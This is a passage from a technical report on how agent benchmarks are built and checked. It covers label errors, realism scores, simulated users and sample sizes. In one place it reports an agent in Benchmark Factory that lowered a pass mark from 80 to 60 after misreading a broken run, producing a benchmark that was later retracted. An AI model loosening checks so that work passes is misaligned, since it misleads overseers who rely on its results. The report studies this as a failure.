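| 20 | 33% |
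| 50 | 64% |

Label errors compound across steps just as agent errors do. If a run must match every label to pass, a perfect agent would score 90% on five-step tasks and 67% on twenty-step tasks. A reader could easily mistake the effect of wrong labels for an agent's difficulty with long chains. Builders who report a drop in performance with depth should therefore check their labels separately at each depth.

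Human disagreement compounds too. At 89.1% agreement per step, two of Fan's annotators would agree on every step of an average 8.5-step run about 37% of the time if their disagreements were independent. The real figure is probably higher because disagreements tend to cluster in the same runs. Grading against a label for the final state avoids this compounding, but whoever wrote the label still had to work through all the steps correctly.

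### Accepting a benchmark because it ranks models as expected

Checking every label by hand is expensive, so Meta tried judging a benchmark by its results. *Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that builds coding benchmarks from a company's merged code changes. GPT-5.5 compares each patch with the one the developers merged and scores it out of 100. The system then runs models grouped into tiers by their supposedly known relative strength. It accepts the benchmark only if every model's pass rate is between 10% and 85% and at least 5 percentage points higher than that of any model in a lower tier.

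If the benchmark fails, the agent changes it and tries again. It changes the selection of tasks first and the pass mark last. It can't change the grader or the expected ranking without evidence from outside the benchmark.

A benchmark built to put Claude Opus 4.7 above Claude Sonnet 4.6 can't be evidence that Opus is better. For one group of developers, Opus initially passed 70% of tasks and Sonnet passed 68%. The agent then switched to larger code changes, replacing 81 of the 96 tasks, and the gap widened, with Opus passing 67% and Sonnet 59%. The first result may have been accurate for the work those developers usually do.

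A false assumption about the ranking can also damage the benchmark. During development, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% because someone had entered an invalid model name. The agent took this as a sign of low ability and lowered the pass mark from 80 to 60. The system accepted the resulting benchmark, and the team later had to retract it.

Shahidi and colleagues knew about the circularity and tested the finished benchmarks on comparisons they hadn't used to build them. GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.4 by 65.8% to 60.5% (p = 0.004), and Opus 4.7 did better with high reasoning effort than with low, 60.6% to 54.4% (p = 0.002). GPT-5.5 was also the grader, so its grades in the first comparison may have been biased toward its own patches. The second comparison avoids this problem because both sets of patches came from the same Claude model. These results are good evidence that the benchmarks measure something related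 to coding ability.

They are much weaker evidence that individual labels are right. The team deliberately tried a grader that read only the agent's account of its work and not the code. It still ranked the models correctly, presumably because better models also write better accounts. The system rejected this grader only because it passed 90% to 96% of the patches, and it could have been accepted with a stricter pass mark.

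Errors that lower every model's score equally don't change the ranking either, so only people reading the tasks could find them. Three engineers reviewed a sample of 30 tasks, with one engineer per task, and 58 of the grader's verdicts. They rated 40 verdicts correct, 13 arguable and 5 wrong. In all five wrong verdicts, the grader failed a patch for leaving out details, such as particular values in a list, that were in the developers' patch but not in the request.

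## Measuring how closely a benchmark resembles real use

Builders have to decide whose use a benchmark should resemble before they can measure how realistic it is. JetBrains chose the users of its own programming tools for its October 2026 study, *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, which covers 4,782 sessions with about 14,000 user messages. Just over half of the sessions had a single user message, and a third had at least three. JetBrains concentrated on that third to study how people interact with an agent over several turns.

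A language model sorted each message into one of 16 types, such as bug fix, planning or code review. Bug fixes made up 25.9% of messages and new features 18.9%, compared with 39.1% and 54.7% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. In the longer sessions, 9.7% of messages were general programming questions and 6.1% asked how the project's own code worked. Users also switched types within a session, and one that opened with a feature request often continued with a question about existing behaviour, some planning and a request for a review. An SWE-Bench Pro task consists of one message, so it can't represent this switching. The labels are approximate, since pairs of classifier models agreed on only 76.1% of them and the researchers had no human labels to check against. But labelling errors can't explain the whole difference, because bug fixes and new features together cover about 45% of real messages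 and 94% of the benchmark.

The researchers then applied the same method to long sessions from three public collections. SpecStory was the most like JetBrains' data but had more planning. In DataClaw, most messages were requests to run something or short operational instructions. SWE-chat, a collection of donated coding sessions, consisted mainly of planning and requests to run things. A builder who uses one of these collections to represent real use therefore gets the habits of a particular group using a particular product. Even within JetBrains' data, including single-message sessions would change the mix. The researchers recommend that builders name the users, the product, the rule for selecting sessions and the date of measurement.

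### Reshaping existing tasks

Building a new benchmark for every group of users would be expensive. JetBrains' alternative, SWE-TaskFlow, keeps the code, the requested change and the tests of an existing task, and changes only what the user says.

A language model splits the original issue into three messages. It must keep every requirement, add none, and make each message something the agent can act on when it arrives. This worked for 700 of the 731 public SWE-Bench Pro tasks. Another model reads the record of an agent solving the task and writes at most three questions about how the code behaves. Each question has a hidden answer and a script that demonstrates that answer from the code, and the answer must be the same before and after the fix. This produced 467 valid questions for 255 of the tasks.

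To measure how close the result is to real use, they compare three distributions: the number of messages per session ($L$), the types of message ($T$), and the transitions from one type to the next ($R$). For a real distribution $P$ and a benchmark distribution $Q$, they calculate the Jensen–Shannon divergence

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \log_2\frac{Q_i}{M_i}, \qquad M_i = \frac{P_i+Q_i}{2}$$

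It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. Each component of the TaskFlow Alignment Score (TFAS) is $S = 1 - \text{JSD}$, and the total is

$$\text{TFAS} = 100\,(S_L \cdot S_T \cdot S_R)^{1/3}$$

Suppose half of users' messages ask for bug fixes and half for explanations, while a benchmark has only bug fixes. The midpoint $M$ is 75% bug fixes and 25% explanations, the divergence is about 0.31, and the component is about 0.69. The benchmark scores 69 out of 100 on message types despite leaving out half of what users ask for, so a score in the seventies indicates less resemblance to real use than it seems to.

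| Version of the 700 tasks | Length | Types | Transitions | TFAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split into three messages | 49.1 | 74.0 | 58.2 | 59.6 |
| Split, with questions in random places | 83.9 | 81.5 | 67.0 | 77.1 |
| Split, with questions placed to maximise the score | 84.0 | 81.5 | 68.8 | 77.8 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from including the questions, and choosing their positions carefully added less than a point. The original one-message tasks score 0 because the target has no one-message sessions and the formula multiplies the components. The score also depends on the choice of target. On a subset of 64 tasks, versions with questions scored only about 44 to 46 against SWE-chat.

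In a pilot, four models attempted all 700 tasks three times with the request in one message and three times with it split across several. Splitting the request roughly doubled the cost per task. Success rates rose for some models and fell for others, by about as much as they varied between repeated runs. The researchers ran no significance tests, so splitting could still have a small effect on success. The effect on cost is clear, and a company that budgeted from the one-message version would badly underestimate its bill.

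The reshaped conversations still differ from real ones in an important way, because all the messages exist before the agent starts and the user can't object to what the agent did. But this also means every agent gets exactly the same messages, which makes comparisons fairer.

### When users leave things out

Splitting may have little effect on success because the agent eventually receives every requirement, whereas real users often never mention some of them. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared 718 opening requests from SWE-chat with the issues in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. In 88% of the real requests, the user gave only the problem or the feature they wanted, sometimes with minor context such as a link. Only 7% of the benchmark issues gave so little information.

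The team shortened the descriptions of 381 benchmark tasks to match the real requests, rewrote them in a casual style and kept the original tests. The success rates of seven models fell by an average of 6.4 percentage points. With four of the models, the team changed one thing at a time. Casual wording had no significant effect, and neither did removing the steps to reproduce a bug or the details of the user's system. Removing the sentence that described the correct behaviour lowered success on bug fixes by 8.0 points. A builder who matched only the length and tone of real requests could therefore miss the difference that affects success most. Harvest avoids this problem by giving agents developers' prompts word for word.

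Some of the drop may come from the labels, because the shortened requests no longer state everything that the tests check. A real developer could also answer the agent's questions, which the benchmark doesn't allow.

The evidence that realistic requests change the ranking of models is weaker. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second and went from 1.0 point behind Qwen3.7 Plus to 0.5 points ahead. Kim and colleagues report a significant shift of 3.7 points between the two models, but their published success rates give a shift of only 1.5 points.

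### Comparing a synthetic set with a real one

JetBrains' score describes only the user's side of a session. Wang, Maddi and colleagues (2026), in *SynAE*, also compare the tool calls and final answers in a synthetic set with those in a real one. They measure three properties:

- **Validity** is the share of tasks whose reference calls or answers actually do what the request asks. An LLM judge decides this unless the builder has a program that can.
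- **Fidelity** is how closely the synthetic set resembles the real one.
- **Diversity** is how varied the synthetic set is, which the team can measure without any real data.

One fidelity measure is the total variation distance between tool-use frequencies. If tool $t$ accounts for a share $P(t)$ of real calls and $Q(t)$ of synthetic ones, the distance is

$$\text{TV}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t |P(t) - Q(t)|$$

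Suppose the shop's real calls are 50% order lookups, 30% policy lookups and 20% refunds, while the synthetic calls are 40%, 20% and 40%. The distance is ½(0.10 + 0.10 + 0.20) = 0.20, so one synthetic call in five would have to use a different tool for the frequencies to match.

Two sets of sessions can contain the same tool calls equally often but in a different order. Suppose every session starts with an order lookup, followed by a policy lookup and a refund, which can come in either order. The policy lookup comes before the refund in 80% of the real sessions but only 30% of the synthetic ones. The distance between the two sets' tool-use frequencies is 0 despite this difference.

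The next-tool measure detects this. For each tool $c$, it compares what comes next in the two sets:

$$D = \sum_c w_c \,\text{TV}\big(P(\cdot \mid c),\, Q(\cdot \mid c)\big)$$

Here $w_c$ is the share of consecutive pairs in the real data that begin with $c$. After an order lookup, the next call is to the policy tool 80% of the time in one set and 30% in the other, a distance of 0.5. After the other two tools, the sets do not differ, because only one call remains. Half of all pairs begin with an order lookup, so $D$ = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The same formula works with a longer history if $c$ stands for the last two calls.

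The third measure asks whether both sets put agents in the same order. For $n$ agents without ties, Spearman's rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between agent $i$'s two ranks. If three agents come first, second and third on the real set, and the last two swap places on the synthetic set, the correlation is 1 − (6 × 2)/(3 × 8) = 0.5.

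### Which damage the measures detected

To test these measures, Wang and colleagues damaged three existing datasets: T1 (conversations about tourist attractions), part of BFCL, and ACP (planning questions). One way they did this was to copy a single item until it filled the whole set, then have a language model write new reference calls or answers for the copies.

| After copying one item throughout | T1 | BFCL |
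|---|---|---|
| Distance between tool-use frequencies | 0.094 | 0.912 |
| Next-tool distance, given two earlier calls | 0.238 | 0.411 |
| Rank correlation | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Diversity of requests | 9.8 → 1.0 | 22.2 → 1.0 |

The diversity score, which is roughly the number of distinct requests, showed the damage on both datasets. Tool-use frequencies showed it on BFCL but hardly changed on T1, probably because most T1 conversations need the same few tools. The rank correlation stayed perfect on T1. It was also perfect on ACP, even though the agents' success rates there changed by an average of 45.5 points.

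Higher diversity can be misleading. When the team hid 90% of the text in T1's requests and had a language model fill the gaps, the diversity of requests rose from 9.8 to 25.0 because much of the set no longer resembled the original. Tool-use frequencies barely changed (0.041), and the rank correlation was again 1.0. Comparing the final answers did reveal the problem, since only 24% of the synthetic answers were still close to a real one.

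The team also replaced the arguments of some tool calls with wrong ones, and validity fell in proportion to the number of tasks they changed. The tool-use and next-tool measures can't detect this kind of damage because they compare only the names of the tools, so a refund on the wrong order scores the same as a refund on the right one.

Changing a benchmark to improve one property can harm another. In one experiment, researchers took a version of T1 that had too few requests about sport, food and culture, and swapped keywords to create more. Diversity rose from 0.48 to 0.65, but validity fell from 1.0 to 0.82. For example, a request for "sporting attractions" could now be followed by a reply offering museums or concerts. Having GPT-4o-mini write new conversations instead raised diversity to 0.70, with validity at 0.99.

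The rank correlations are the weakest part of these experiments, because they come from only three agents, all small models with at most about 8 billion parameters. If the synthetic set ordered three agents at random, the correlation would be at least 0.5 half the time. Scores can also change a lot even when the correlation is perfect. On one synthetic version of T1, the agents scored 100%, 64% and 56%, compared with 100%, 96% and 64% on the original. The order is the same, but the synthetic scores make the second agent look far less reliable than it is.

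A more basic limitation is that all three "real" datasets are benchmarks, not production data. The experiments show that the measures can detect deliberate damage to a benchmark, but not how well they would detect the differences between synthetic tasks and a company's logs, where users abandon requests, misspell names and change their minds.

*SIMTRACE* (Lu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared synthetic shopping sessions with real ones recorded at Shopify on how sessions ended, how often shoppers took each action, and which action followed which. Its method came closest to the real sessions on seven of eight measures. The aim was to imitate shoppers rather than to grade agents, though, and the method deliberately balances sessions that end in browsing, an abandoned cart or a checkout, so the shops' real proportions may be quite different.

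### Simulated users compared with people

Many agent benchmarks also need to simulate the user. Annotators couldn't tell SWE-Together's simulated users from real ones, but a simulated user that sounds real can still make the agent's job too easy.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models in the role of the customer on τ-bench. The people covered all 165 tasks, with three conversations per task. The agent, always GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most general-purpose models as the customer, and its highest success rate with any of them was 77.8%.

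The simulated customers were more polite than people and gave more details at once. Of GPT-4o's messages, 49.0% were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, and 1.0% were short, compared with 29.0% of people's. A simulated customer might give a full name, email address and order number in its first message, whereas a person might write only that they need help with a return. People also complained more directly when something went wrong. In surveys after the conversations, GPT-5.1 rated the agent much more human-like than people did.

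The team combined four measures of behaviour, one of agent success and one of survey ratings into an index from 0 to 100. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. More capable models weren't consistently better at simulating customers. In a test on 50 tasks, the team also told GPT-5-mini how people differ from simulators. Some of its behaviour became more humanlike, but its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

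Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, studied 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They chose three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, based on how often a GPT-4o agent had succeeded with a GPT-4o customer in five runs. By design, the average success rate with simulated customers was therefore 50%. With American participants it was 45.2%, which looks like a fairly small difference. But the average conceals errors in both directions:

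- On tasks where the agent had always failed with the simulator, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people.
- On tasks where it had succeeded in three of five runs, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people.

Some of the gap on the hardest tasks is probably due to chance. An agent that solves a task one time in five will still fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so some "impossible" tasks would have looked easier in another set of runs with the same simulator.

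The choice of simulator also affected the agent's success rate. On all 115 retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. A gap that large could easily change an agent's leaderboard rank if teams used different simulators.

The agent's success rate also varied with the person using it. It succeeded 50.6% of the time with American speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, a difference that remained after adjusting for age, education and experience with AI. Differences between countries weren't statistically significant. A simulator that matched the average person would still fail to reproduce the gap between the two American groups.

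Neither study measures success with real customers, because the participants were acting out written instructions. Their mistakes in following those instructions probably explain part of the difference between people and simulators. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the user alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulators. If a participant forgets to ask for the second of two returns, the grader fails an agent that did everything the participant asked. Real customers can also be vague or mistaken, but they have no script to misread. So although the simulators are clearly too cooperative, the drop from 77.8% to 63.6% may overstate how much worse the agent would do in a real shop.

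### Checking a simulated user

*SWE-WhatIf* tests a simulated user on three dimensions, including how well it replicates the real user's behaviour and how well it adapts to a different agent. To test replication, the paper compares the simulator's replies with the real user's at each point in the recorded session. To test adaptation, it replays the session with one agent that repeats the actions the user objected to and another that avoids them. A good simulator should let the second agent succeed with less correction. *UserArena* (2026) similarly tests simulated shoppers on both single decisions and whole sessions that the simulator runs freely. Whole sessions matter because small differences can build up over many decisions.

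These measures can miss faults in user simulators. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, gave simulators ten deliberate faults, such as pursuing the wrong goal, approving broken work or favouring one agent, and checked whether existing measures scored the faulty simulators lower. Three earlier sets of measures each detected only five or six of the faults, and none detected favouritism, which is especially harmful in a benchmark that ranks agents.

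Some measures scored faulty simulators higher than normal ones. The best measure in one set, VISTA, gave simulated users that approved broken work a score at least as high as the normal group's about 99% of the time. In another test, ending conversations too early made the simulated users look more realistic on the team's own measures of group behaviour, because the normal simulator wrote more messages than real users and the shorter conversations brought the averages closer together.

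The team's own set of measures detected all ten faults, but the team also chose the faults, and a set counted as detecting a fault if any one of its measures fell reliably. A fault is also easier to detect when every simulated user has it. When only half the users approved broken work, none of the team's measures of group behaviour could distinguish the whole group from a normal one.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues then tested six simulators on 351 real sessions, in which people worked with agents on things like web apps and games. The simulator that behaved most like real users wasn't the one that best reproduced the ranking of agents based on real users' reactions. The same language model classified the real and simulated reactions, so its mistakes could affect both.

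### Resemblance and usefulness

A benchmark can be useful for choosing between agents without reproducing real success rates. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) found that subsets of tasks from eight agent benchmarks preserved the ranking of agents better than their absolute scores. If a simulator makes tasks equally easier for every agent, the ranking stays the same. Wu and colleagues found that SWE-Together's simulator kept to the original users' requests about equally well with six of the seven models, with overall scores of 0.70 to 0.72, and slightly less well with GPT-5.5, at 0.68.

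Other differences affect some agents more than others. Suppose a shop's policy allows only a half refund for 20 of every 100 real refund requests, while every request in a synthetic set qualifies for a full refund. Agent A applies the policy and gets 90% of both kinds right. Agent B gets 95% of the full refunds right but every partial refund wrong, because it always refunds the full price.

| | Real requests | Synthetic requests |
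|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 90% | 90% |
| Agent B | 76% | 95% |

The reference calls in both sets use the same tools in the same order and differ only in the amount. The tool-use and next-tool distances are therefore both zero, yet the synthetic set ranks the agents the wrong way round.

A synthetic set can also suit some decisions but not others. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) compared synthetic and human-written questions for systems that search documents before answering. The two sets produced similar rankings of search settings, such as how much text to retrieve, but considerably different rankings of language models. The synthetic questions were simpler and more specific, and GPT-4o had written them, which may have favoured its own style. A team could reasonably use such questions to tune its search but not to choose its model.

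The most direct check is to compare agents on both kinds of task. Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest running all the agents with simulated users, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes easy and hard ones. If the ranking changes, the team knows not to rely on the simulator for choosing between those agents. The smaller set needs enough tasks to distinguish the agents, since agents with similar scores can change places by chance.

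Builders sometimes have good reasons to make a benchmark unlike current use. Users may avoid asking for work that their present agent can't do, and a request that could destroy a database may be too rare to appear in a sample that matches real frequencies. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* recommends testing such requests in separate sets, each with its own score. These sets aren't meant to match everyday use, so a low alignment score isn't a fault in them. It may still matter whether a model can recognise them as tests, particularly if they measure caution.

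## Combining logs, expert review and synthesis in one benchmark

Companies often can't publish their logs, experts are slow to write tasks, and language models don't know what a product's users ask for. Builders can work around these problems by combining the three sources. WildToolBench, a benchmark from Tencent, takes its patterns from logs, its first drafts from language models and its final labels from experts. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild*, describe how they built it:

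1. They studied user logs for habits that make tool use difficult, and sampled real requests for language models to imitate.
2. They collected descriptions of about 1,600 public APIs, which are services that other software can call. Experts corrected the set of tools chosen for each scenario.
3. A model playing the user wrote four tasks for each conversation. It drafted several versions of each follow-up task, and experts chose the best one and edited it.
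4. A model playing the assistant carried out the tasks. Five experts checked every tool call, corrected mistakes and marked which calls depended on which.
5. Experts repeatedly reviewed random samples of 20% of the data until they found no more errors. The share of sound items rose from 62% to 100%.

The 100% comes from the team's own reviewers, and outside audits have found faults in many hand-checked benchmarks. The most common problem Yu's reviewers found was overly tidy conversations. In one, the user asked about the weather in Beijing and then asked, "What is the weather like in Shanghai today?" A reviewer changed the second question to "How about Shanghai?"

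Nine experts spent a month producing the benchmark's 256 conversations, which contain 1,024 tasks. The tasks are split evenly among four kinds: those that need one tool call, those that need several, those that need no tool, and those that require the agent to ask a question first. The conversations are rewritten model drafts rather than real logs, which protects users' privacy. The logs mainly supplied three user habits: putting several simple requests in one message, leaving out information that came up earlier, and switching between tasks, questions and chat. The benchmark therefore covers the habits that Yu's team noticed and chose, but not necessarily in the proportions found in the logs.

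### Why no model passed 15%

Yu and colleagues tested 57 models, and none exceeded 15% session accuracy, the share of conversations in which a model gets all four tasks right. Gemini 2.0 Thinking came first with 14.5%, one conversation ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro with 14.1%. On individual tasks, the two models scored 61% and 56%.

Most of the gap between these two kinds of score comes from requiring four successes in a row. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 70.3% of first tasks right, 56.6% of second tasks, 53.5% of third tasks and 44.5% of fourth tasks. If its successes were independent, it would complete a whole conversation with a probability of

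$$0.703 \times 0.566 \times 0.535 \times 0.445 \approx 0.095$$

That would be about 24 of the 256 conversations, but the model completed 36. Its successes were concentrated in certain conversations, probably because some are easier than others. The low session accuracy therefore isn't evidence of a weakness in long conversations beyond the falling scores on individual tasks.

The paper compares these session accuracies with scores on older benchmarks, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro's 62.5% on τ-bench. The model's 56% on individual WildToolBench tasks is arguably a fairer comparison, although one τ-bench customer can also ask for several things. WildToolBench still looks harder by that measure, but the gap is much smaller than the fourfold one based on session accuracy.

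Tasks from the same conversation also provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated tasks. *evalci*, a software library for comparing evaluation results, accounts for this kind of grouping. *evalci* (2026) cites a finding that the corrected standard errors can be more than three times the usual ones. For groups of $m$ tasks whose results have a correlation of $r$, the standard error grows by a factor of

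$$\sqrt{1+(m-1)r}$$

With four tasks per conversation, the factor can't exceed two. Gemini 2.5 Pro's standard error on individual tasks is therefore between 1.6 and 3.1 points.

WildToolBench's grader handles dependencies better than one that stores a single sequence, because it lists every path that respects the dependencies the experts marked, including paths on which the agent makes several calls at once. The refund task from the start of this report would have five paths: the three orders already given, and two in which the agent fetches the policy in the same round as one of the other lookups. A separate score measures how often the agent takes one of the shortest paths, which for the refund task are the two with a shared round.

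However, a call that isn't on any valid path ends the attempt, even if it's a harmless extra lookup. Redundant calls made up 31.7% of GPT-5's errors, or about 165 tasks. If all such calls were harmless, accepting them would raise accuracy on individual tasks from 49% to 65% for GPT-5 and from 57% to 64% for Claude Sonnet 4, putting GPT-5 ahead. Some of the extra calls were surely real mistakes, but the strict grading may help explain why GPT-5 finished behind ToolACE2-8B, a much smaller model specialised in tool use.

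### User behaviour and task complexity

Yu and colleagues conclude that the real difficulty in tool use comes from how people behave, not from artificially complex tasks. They support this by comparing accuracy across kinds of missing information and across conversations with more or fewer switches between task types. No model exceeded 50% accuracy when it needed information from much earlier in the conversation. Accuracy also fell as users switched task types more often, by up to 30 points for some models.

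These experiments compare different tasks, although the paper calls them controlled. A conversation without switches might consist of four easy questions that need no tool, while one with three switches must contain other kinds of task. Yu and colleagues themselves say that tasks with frequent switches are inherently more difficult. A proper control would give models the same task with and without the behaviour being tested. The reviewers' edits produced suitable pairs, such as the full question about Shanghai and "How about Shanghai?", so a team could run this test without much extra work.

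Gemini 2.5 Pro also did worse on more complex tasks. It solved 55% of tasks that needed one call and 36% of those that needed several. Among tasks with several calls, it solved 49% when all the calls could run in parallel, but only 14% when some depended on others and some didn't. A task that needs no tool calls can still be difficult if the user leaves something out, and the model handled only 47% of the tasks where it had to ask for clarification.

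WildToolBench provides little evidence about long chains. Its tasks average 1.92 tool steps, and the published percentages imply that only about 16 of the 1,024 tasks consist purely of calls that depend on one another. One more success raises a model's score on those tasks by more than six percentage points.

The newest models tested, such as GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, came out in 2025, so the 15% ceiling may not apply to models from late 2026.

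### Four other mixtures

Other teams combine these methods differently. *REALCLI* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turns logs of command-line work into tasks and adds a simulated user. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) starts from the most common requests to personal assistants. *Workspace-Bench 1.0* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) bases office tasks on a questionnaire instead of logs. Shopify's *Building Production Ready Agentic Systems* explains how the company evaluates Sidekick, its assistant for online merchants.

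| | Taken from real use | Generated | Written or checked by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildToolBench | Users' habits and example requests | First drafts of conversations and tool calls | Experts edit the requests and check every call |
| RealCLI | Goals, constraints and failures from logs | Instructions, environments, solutions, tests and user scripts | Experts review the finished tasks |
| ShellBench | Subjects of common requests | Short scenario descriptions | Developers build the files and tasks, and four reviewers check them |
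| Workspace-Bench | Employees' descriptions of their work | Folder structures and many of the files | Annotators write the tasks, rubrics and dependency graphs |
| Shopify Sidekick | Merchants' conversations | Simulated merchants and judges' verdicts | At least three product experts label the conversations |

**RealCLI** has the paired comparison that WildToolBench lacks. Liu's pipeline condenses logs into reusable patterns, then generates tasks from those patterns. It keeps a task only if the reference solution passes the tests and an agent that does nothing fails them. Each of the 101 tasks has two versions with the same environment and tests. One gives the agent the full specification at the start. In the other, a simulated user holds back about 16 pieces of the specification and raises six prepared situations, such as asking the agent to package sensitive files.

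In the Claude Code harness, 11 models solved an average of 47.4% of tasks with the full specification and 46.8% with the simulated user. Adding the user turned failure into success in 17.9% of cases and success into failure in 18.5%, though some of those changes must be ordinary variation between runs. Spreading out the information therefore did no measurable harm to average task success. This fits JetBrains' pilot with split requests and counts against the broad version of Yu's claim. But the simulated user eventually supplies every missing piece, which RealSWE's users don't.

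Among runs with the simulated user that solved the task, 91% failed at least one check on how the agent worked with the user. This rate is high partly because each task has about 16 checks. An agent with an independent 86% chance of passing each one would fail at least one about as often. The individual results are more informative. Models handled successive changes to the requirements 98.8% of the time but kept to earlier constraints only 54.4% of the time.

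RealCLI's pipeline sends easy tasks back to be made harder, and the team spreads the prepared situations evenly across its categories, so the benchmark doesn't preserve the difficulty of the work in its logs. A success rate near 47% therefore doesn't predict how often an agent would complete ordinary command-line work.

**ShellBench** stays closer to the most common requests, but takes only the topics of its tasks from users. Koc's team grouped 10,456,576 queries from people who had agreed to share them, and kept the 250 largest groups. GPT-6.1 Sol was given 100 queries from each group, labelled 233 groups coherent and wrote a scenario description for each of those. Developers then built workspaces with emails, spreadsheets, receipts and outdated records. Two people reviewed each workspace, and two senior reviewers had to accept the finished task.

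The models tested on the 100 tasks include current ones, and the best, GPT-6 Astra, passed 62.5% of its attempts. An LLM judge grades 90 of the tasks, and an agent passes one of these only if it meets every item on the rubric. In one task, the agent has to choose a restaurant for a group and name the files that support the choice. The choice was right in 522 of 531 attempts, but only 152 attempts passed. Another 331 failed only because the agent didn't name the right files.

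In 77 of the 100 tasks, the request includes a question about which files the agent used. Naming sources is useful, but real users probably ask for this much less often. The people who wrote the rubrics therefore added much of the difficulty to tasks whose subjects came from logs.

ShellBench's judge also fails some good runs. In a sample of its decisions, human annotators confirmed 186 of 198 passes but only 64 of 80 fails. One wrong fail is enough to fail a whole task. Koc (2026), in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks*, reports that GPT-6 Astra passed 75.1% of tasks at least once in three attempts and 48.8% all three times, and says the judge may explain some of the difference. In a separate check, the judge graded 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly and gave 6 of them both a pass and a fail.

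**Workspace-Bench** relies most on people for its labels. ByteDance employees described their work in a questionnaire, and experts condensed the answers into 154 scenarios. Twenty-five annotators used these scenarios to write 388 tasks, along with reference outputs and rubrics. The simulated workspaces contain 20,476 files. Some are public documents, and the rest are emails, notes and reports that language models wrote to go with them. Experts checked that the files made sense together.

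Unlike logs, a questionnaire can capture work that people don't yet give to an agent. But employees may describe the tasks they remember best or consider important, and researchers can't calculate from their answers how often each task occurs.

Annotators also drew a dependency graph for each task, with an average of 5.1 links among 4.7 files. These links connect files, so they don't measure the dependency depth of the agent's tool calls. *WorkSurface-Bench* (Liang, Qiang and colleagues, 2026), a new benchmark built from 100 of the tasks, classifies the graphs as one-hop, which suggests that they mostly record direct links instead of long chains.

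The best agent on Workspace-Bench met about 60% of the rubric items, compared with 80.7% for people using AI tools. This score isn't directly comparable to GPT-6 Astra's 62.5% on ShellBench, because Workspace-Bench gives credit for each item, whereas ShellBench requires all of them. Workspace-Bench tasks have an average of 19.1 items, so an agent that met 60% of them would complete very few tasks perfectly. The agents tested on Workspace-Bench are also older.

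**Shopify** bases its evaluation mainly on real conversations, which it samples from production instead of trying to list everything merchants might ask. Product experts label the conversations on several criteria. At first, the LLM judge barely agreed with the experts beyond chance (kappa 0.02). After repeated changes to its instructions, agreement reached 0.61, compared with 0.69 among the experts. To test a new version of Sidekick, Shopify has a language model extract the merchant's goals from a real conversation, then play the merchant and write new replies to pursue those goals with the new version.

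Another account from Shopify describes training a model without production data. The model builds automated workflows, such as sending an email when stock runs low. The feature had no users yet, so engineers took workflows that merchants had built by hand and had a language model write a request that might have led to each one. The new model matched the existing agent on 300 handmade examples.

Shopify then gave the new model 1% of real traffic. Merchants switched on its workflows 35% less often than the existing agent's. They were asking for things the benchmark didn't cover, such as changing existing workflows, setting up emails and connecting other companies' apps. Some only had a question and didn't want a workflow. Shopify found the activation rate noisy, since merchants have many reasons not to switch something on, but the gap led engineers to the missing requests. They closed the gap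 in two weeks by adding real conversations to the training data.

### How many tasks a rare case needs

Even a benchmark drawn at random from production can miss uncommon requests. If a type of request makes up a share $p$ of traffic, the chance that a random sample of $n$ tasks contains at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

| Share of traffic | 100 tasks | 500 tasks | 2,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 87% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
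| 0.5% | 39% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 39% | 86% |

Harvest and SWE-Together each have a little over 100 tasks. A benchmark of that size would probably miss a type of request that makes up 0.5% of traffic, even if the filters didn't remove it.

Measuring an agent's success on a rare type takes many more examples than merely finding one. Suppose deep tasks make up 2% of traffic, and an agent solves 40% of them. A random sample of 500 tasks will contain about 10 deep ones. The standard error of the success rate on those ten is

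$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{10}} \approx 0.155$$

or about 15 points. The 95% margin of error is twice that, so the builder can't distinguish an agent that solves 20% of deep tasks from one that solves 60%. With 200 deep tasks, the standard error falls to about 3.5 points.

A random sample would need 10,000 tasks to contain 200 deep ones. At SWE-Together's yield of about one task per 100 sessions, that would take roughly a million sessions. It takes much less work to search the logs for deep requests, or to generate some, and add them to the sample.

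Running the ten deep tasks 20 times each isn't the same as having 200 of them. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two sources of uncertainty. For $M$ tasks with $N$ attempts each, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{\tau^2 + \mathbb{E}[\rho(1-\rho)]/N}{M}$$

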